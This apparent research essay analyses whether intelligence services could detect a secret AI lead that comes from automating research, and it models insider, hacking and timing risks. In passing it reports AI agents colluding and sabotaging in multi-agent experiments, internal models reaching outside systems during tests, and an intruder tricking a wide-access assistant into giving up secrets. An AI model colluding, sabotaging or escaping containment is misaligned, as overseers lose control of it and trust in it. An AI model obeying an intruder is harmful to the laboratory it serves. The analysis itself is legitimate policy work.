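A company could begin by replacing many of its junior researchers with AI. It would move the researchers to other projects, since many departures at once might attract attention. A very small team of scientists would then direct thousands of AI workers. Other AI systems would monitor all company computer use for signs of a leak and profile employees to keep likely whistleblowers off sensitive work.

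Withholding information from staff usually slows research, because people lack facts they need. AI assistants with wide access might solve this by giving each employee only the facts a task requires. For example, an engineer speeding up training code would learn what the code does, but not what the finished model can do.

The author admits that the chance of a leak depends on how important the secret is as well as how many people know it, and automation reduces only the number of people. Someone who thought their employer was secretly building superintelligence would have a stronger reason to tell somebody than an engineer improving a chatbot. A reviewer of the post doubted that laboratories would reorganise so drastically, because they respect their employees' wishes and large companies change slowly. The author thought this objection was reasonable but not very important.

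Another objection, from a commenter, is that a small lead would be worth less if many companies were competing, because cheap models can do much of what expensive ones do. The commenter added that if only one or two companies could make a major breakthrough, governments would know which ones to watch. That would help an intelligence service choose a target, but the service would still have to get inside the company.

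### Small teams directing many agents in 2026

Two Anthropic projects come close to the arrangement in the post. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude rewrote the theorem's proof so that a computer could check every step. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, had set out to see whether Claude could make progress on the problem. Claude finished it in 11 days, working largely autonomously, and wrote 13 million lines of code.

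In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Lance Martin, 2026) reported that 1,000 agents had repeated the work in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. One agent divided the work among the other 999, and during the run it received only automatic reminders of the time left. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. Software checked every command before it ran, and a second system reviewed the agents' actions. Anthropic presented these controls as safety measures, but they would also help keep research secret.

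The projects are weaker evidence about AI research. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem, and the 1,000 agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the earlier project. A computer could also check each proof. Testing a new training method may require training a large model, and somebody has to decide which methods get the chips. OpenAI's 10,000 agents did produce a new result on the Navier–Stokes problem, but a computer could check that too. The projects therefore show that small teams can direct huge AI workforces for days on problems with checkable answers, but not that twenty people could run a leading laboratory for a year.

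AI workers may also need more supervision than the argument assumes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. The post concedes that managers can store an AI system's internal states without understanding them, and may not be able to check that it is doing its task. A laboratory that employed people to check its agents' work would have to share the secret with them. Internal models at four companies also reached outside systems during tests in the summer of 2026 (Alexander Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026), and such incidents have exposed some of the laboratories' activity to outsiders.

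The race to solve the Navier–Stokes problem is a better test of whether a few people can keep a secret. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year before their breakthrough on 15 August. By 1 September, a competitor, OpenAI, had heard a rumour of it, apparently without any spying. The two were not running a secret project, however, and a laboratory with strict rules would probably keep a secret better.

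The pair had also been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on those sessions or had access to them, and OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data. Whatever happened in this case, anyone who does research with another company's AI gives that company a copy of the work. A leading laboratory can avoid this by using its own models, but a Chinese laboratory that relied on American models to write its training code could not.

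### How much fewer insiders would matter

Suppose that each person who knows about a covert lead has a 0.5% chance of becoming a human source for a particular foreign service within a year. If the insiders act independently, the chance that at least one of *n* insiders becomes a source is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is about 99% for 1,000 insiders and about 10% for 20. If the service also has a separate 50% chance of breaking into the network, its chance of either recruiting one of the 20 insiders or breaking in is about 55%.

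| Insiders | Chance of at least one human source | Chance of a human source or a network intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | More than 99% |
| 100 | 39% | 70% |
| 20 | 10% | 55% |
| 5 | 2% | 51% |

In this example, cutting the number of insiders from 1,000 to 20 nearly eliminates the threat of recruitment, but the laboratory can't get the total risk much below 50% without better network security. A company that automated its research but neglected network security would gain much less secrecy than the post suggests.

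Insiders' chances of becoming sources are not independent, because the same conditions affect everyone in a laboratory. Strict security makes every insider harder to recruit, while a frightening test result could give several of them a reason to talk. Suppose the laboratory is equally likely to be strict, with a 0.1% yearly chance for each insider, or careless, with a 0.9% chance. The average is still 0.5%, but the chance of at least one source among 1,000 insiders is about 82%, compared with 99% if each insider had an independent 0.5% chance. With 20 insiders, the two figures are nearly the same. Human sources and network intrusions are not independent either, since a recruited employee can hand over a password.

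Each person's chance of becoming a source would probably also change as the workforce shrank. An intelligence service that had spread its recruiters over 1,000 people could concentrate them on 20. If this raised each person's chance to 5%, the chance of getting at least one source would be 64%. But the laboratory could choose the 20 people it trusted most and watch them closely. If this cut each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of getting at least one source would be 2%. A rate that low is plausible, since fewer than one in a thousand Manhattan Project employees are known to have spied for the Soviet Union.

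A laboratory can monitor its insiders more closely when there are fewer of them. If monitoring software flagged 1% of innocent insiders each month, a laboratory with 1,000 insiders would have about ten false alarms a month to investigate. A laboratory with 20 would have about one every five months and could investigate each one thoroughly.

Twenty may also be too low an estimate of how many people would know that something had changed. Data centre maintenance staff could notice that most of the chips had switched to internal work, security staff would read the alerts, and executives would have to approve the spending. Any government officials examining the model would also know. A laboratory can cut its research staff much faster than it can cut the total number of people who know.

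### What one intrusion could reach

Human researchers keep much of what they know in their heads, but agents that lose their memory after each task have to write down anything the next agent will need. The 1,000 agents in Anthropic's experiment shared a database where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work, and they kept their code and plans in a shared repository. Claude's early attempts to rewrite the proof had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project, so a laboratory can't easily do without such records.

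An intruder who copied the same kind of records from an AI research project might get its methods, failed experiments and schedule all at once, which would help with both detection and erosion. The intruder could even get the research judgement that human scientists rarely write down, because in an automated laboratory much of it would be in the agents' notes and the model's weights.

The records are also much smaller than the weights. Anthropic's agents produced about 6 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, during the 11-day project. At roughly four bytes each, that is 24 gigabytes, which could leave the network in a little over five hours at 10 megabits a second, compared with more than 18 days for two terabytes of weights.

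Spies used to struggle with this much material too. One person reading at normal speed would need about 150 working years to get through 6 billion tokens. An intelligence service can now use its own AI agents to search for mentions of a new model or a change in the pace of research. The laboratory could respond by having its agents write false records alongside the real ones, and the service might then need a human source to identify the genuine project.

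Some of the tools that protect secrets would also collect them in one place. An AI system that looks for leaks has to read everybody's messages, and an assistant that controls what each employee may know needs wide access. An intruder who could trick such an assistant into answering questions would have something close to a well-informed human source. According to Gizmodo, Google found that a China-linked hacking group it calls UNC6508 was researching vulnerabilities in AI models.

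Concentration also helps the defenders. Each of Anthropic's 1,000 sandboxes connected to the outside only through a gateway, which gives a security team far less to watch than thousands of employees' laptops. Automation could therefore make a break-in less likely but a successful one much more damaging.

### Faster and cheaper attacks

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Alexander Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers use software that security testers developed to look for weaknesses in systems they had permission to attack. The software is faster and more thorough than people working without it, learns immediately from its failures and costs little to run. It can take minutes to find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for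 years.

International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026) describes an attack that Google's researchers reported in September. The attackers took control of a cloud resource, then in less than six hours planned, built and ran a campaign to steal login credentials. They collected more than 23,800 secrets, including keys to cloud and AI services. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) adds that attackers were targeting companies' proprietary AI. By 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing a growing shift to attack software in which several AI agents work together.

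UNC6508 has run an open model inside its victims' own cloud systems, which leaves less of a trail than using a commercial AI service. This technique could be especially useful for detecting a covert lead, because a model running inside a laboratory's network could read thousands of files and send out a single page of conclusions, which is too little data for a limit on outgoing data to stop.

None of this shows that AI can break into a well-guarded laboratory. The NCSC said that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also found the tools easy to detect, though it warned that future ones might be stealthier. A spy who wants to follow a laboratory's progress for a year can't accept that risk of detection, even if a criminal stealing passwords in an afternoon can. For now, the tools are probably more useful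 against suppliers, investors and former employees than against the systems that hold a laboratory's best models.

Defenders have AI too. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said AI was helping people find and fix weaknesses faster than ever. The developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, had fixed more than a thousand weaknesses in its core in one month. David Chismon, also of the NCSC, still expected attackers to benefit more in the short term, because defenders can't yet use AI as freely.

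AI laboratories may be an exception to Chismon's rule, because they can search their own networks with their best models before anyone else has access to those models. A laboratory with a large covert lead would have much better AI than the spies attacking it, which would make the lead harder to detect. This advantage would be smallest at the start of the lead, when a warning would be most useful to the rival.

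### Case officers under surveillance

AI makes case officers' work harder by making them easier to follow. Mulligan writes that following a well-trained officer used to take several teams of people, so only the most capable security services could do it regularly. Cheap cameras and drones can now do much of this surveillance. If an officer enters a building, AI could send a drone to cover each exit. If the officer brushes past someone in the street, AI could identify that person and start following them too.

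Such a system can't detect everything. Any of the paper cups that people drop in the street every day might have a memory card glued inside. A security service can't examine them all, but it can examine every cup that a known intelligence officer drops. Mulligan concludes that officers will need better cover and more of them will have to work without a diplomatic post. A leaked list of their names, which used to be damaging but manageable, could become catastrophic.

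Officers can also use AI to choose meeting places and plan routes, but the other side can use the same tools to predict their choices. Mulligan advises mixing in some unpredictable human judgement. Whether AI makes spying harder or easier probably depends on the country. China has fewer restrictions on watching people than the United States, so AI surveillance is likely to hamper American officers in Hangzhou more than Chinese ones in San Francisco.

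Mulligan still expects human sources to become more valuable, and compares spying to betting on horses. In the 1980s some gamblers made fortunes by using statistics to bet against people who relied on experience. Once every serious gambler had the statistics, no one had an advantage from them, and success again depended on personal insight. In the same way, if AI gives every state good satellite analysis and hacking tools, the advantage will go to states with information that those tools can't collect. Mulligan's examples include leaders' intentions and files on computers with no network connection. For a covert AI lead, the equivalent would be what a company's executives plan to do with a model and how far they trust its test results.

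Mulligan concedes that the total value of human spying will fall if fewer people have access to important information. This matters to a government trying to detect a lead. A source inside a laboratory with 20 insiders might be extremely valuable, but the government's intelligence service has to find one first, and in the earlier example it would fail nine times out of ten.

### Insiders with reasons to talk

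Each insider who remained after automation would probably know more than a typical employee does now. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers can give each one a small part of the work, but twenty people directing the whole programme would need to know how the parts fitted together. Any of the twenty could tell a foreign service how large the lead was and how fast it was growing, and their reports would in some ways be easier to interpret than a junior employee's.

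Former insiders could be useful too. Researchers who had moved to other projects would know that AI had replaced them, which is much of what a foreign government would want to know. Some would resent being replaced, and others might be frightened of what the company was building. Their knowledge of its methods would soon go out of date, so they could reveal the company's lead but would be less able to help a rival close it.

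A worried employee might also go to the press, and a foreign government could then learn of the lead without any spying. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* predicted that people would dismiss such a warning as hype. A commenter replied that whistleblowers would need proof, such as research the models had produced, logs of them working or a large amount of internal correspondence. The author agreed that whistleblowers might be more credible than the post had suggested. The commenter added that a company could arrange frequent false leaks so that nobody would believe a true one. An intelligence service could ask its source for the logs, though AI also makes those easier to forge.

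### Whether a report would arrive in time

A short intelligence explosion could be over before any of these methods produced a report. Arnold warned in AI Frontiers that MAIM depends on rivals having time to observe a project's progress, and that a laboratory could make a breakthrough and deploy it before they clearly understood what was happening. Arnold cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described a fast takeoff, or rapid intelligence explosion, as lasting minutes, hours or days.

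Abecassis made a related argument in the essay for MIRI. Even if fully automated research took months to produce superintelligence, a government that waited for that research to start would be reacting at the last possible moment. Permitted uses of AI, such as writing software, are only a short step from a decisive advantage. Abecassis would rather governments acted on an earlier sign that is easier to monitor, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres.

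Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections allow months to years, which would give rivals "plenty of time to disrupt" the project. But earlier in the same essay, they wrote that a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage "only shortly after" starting research at machine speed. The two statements are consistent if "shortly" can mean a few months, but that may not be plenty of time for a government. They added that states could agree on earlier warning lines if automated research proved too late a signal, which concedes part of Abecassis's point.

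The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle the dispute. Anthropic's second run on Fermat's Last Theorem was about nine times as fast as the first, but it used many more agents and started with some of the earlier results. The run shows how quickly many agents can finish work that divides into parts, but not how quickly each generation of AI can produce a better one, which chips or slow experiments could limit.

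A simple model shows why the difference between months and years matters so much to spies. Suppose that reports take 12 months to arrive on average, and that the chance of a report arriving in the next week is the same however long the service has already waited. Arrival times then follow an exponential distribution, and the chance that a report has arrived within *t* months is 1 − e^(−*t*/12), where e is about 2.718. The table also includes a service whose reports take three months on average, perhaps because it already has a source in the company.

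| Length of the intelligence explosion | Chance of a report in time, with an average delay of 12 months | Chance of a report in time, with an average delay of 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8% | 28% |
| 3 months | 22% | 63% |
| 12 months | 63% | 98% |
| 24 months | 86% | More than 99% |

A report is of little use if it arrives too late for leaders to act on it. If leaders needed six months to check a report and agree on a response, the service would have to deliver it in the first half of a 12-month explosion. With an average delay of 12 months, the chance of that is 39%. In the historical cases, leaders often took much longer than six months.

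A sceptical government might want two independent reports before it believed that a rival was ahead. If it had two sources, each with an average delay of 12 months, the chance that both would report would be about 5% within three months and about 40% within 12 months. A short intelligence explosion makes it much harder to correct a mistake, because the government has to act on one report or do nothing.

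The number of insiders also affects how long a rival waits for a source. If each insider's 0.5% yearly chance of becoming a source is spread evenly over the year, a laboratory with 1,000 insiders would produce a new source about every two and a half months on average, and one with 20 would produce one about every ten years. Adding the 50% yearly chance of a network intrusion would cut the average wait for either kind of access at the smaller laboratory to about 15 months, and most of the warning would come from hacking.

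Outsiders who follow only public models would notice even later. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues, in an author's reply to a comment, that progress could be smooth inside a company and look sudden from outside. If a company released a model every three months while its research ran at four times the normal pace, each release would contain a year's worth of normal progress. By the time a rival saw the jump between releases, the company's lead would already have grown.

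Spying may be easier if AI speeds up research gradually, as Abecassis expects, because a service could start watching while a laboratory still employed many researchers. The useful warning period could then be longer than the intelligence explosion itself, provided the government was willing to act on evidence that research was speeding up, without waiting for full automation.

### Kinds of spying in short and long explosions

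Automation makes recruiting new human sources much harder, but it may make a successful network intrusion more revealing. How much this helps a rival's intelligence service depends on whether it has access before the intelligence explosion begins. The table gives rough judgements for a laboratory that has cut its insiders to a few dozen and has good but not exceptional security.

| Kind of spying | Explosion lasting weeks | Explosion lasting several months | Explosion lasting a year or more |
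|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting a new human source | Almost certainly too slow | Unlikely to work | Possible, especially among displaced staff |
| Human source already among the insiders | Might report in time | Good chance of a useful report | Very good chance, unless security finds the source |
| New network intrusion | Unlikely to work in time | Possible | Fairly likely |
| Network access already in place | Best chance of any warning | Very good chance | Good chance, though defenders have longer to find it |
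| Gossip and public clues | A rumour at most | Likely to reveal that something has happened, but not how much | Likely to reveal a large lead |

A useful source might lose access just as the intelligence explosion began, because the laboratory would be moving people off the project. A hacker would not have this problem if the agents kept using the same databases. But a laboratory that was about to start might rebuild its systems from scratch, which could remove intruders it had never noticed.

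Both sides have a reason to act early. A spy agency that waits for signs of an intelligence explosion before seeking access will probably be too late if the explosion lasts less than a year, so it has to target laboratories that may never have a lead worth reporting. A laboratory's security in the years before an explosion could matter more than any restrictions it imposes once the explosion has started.
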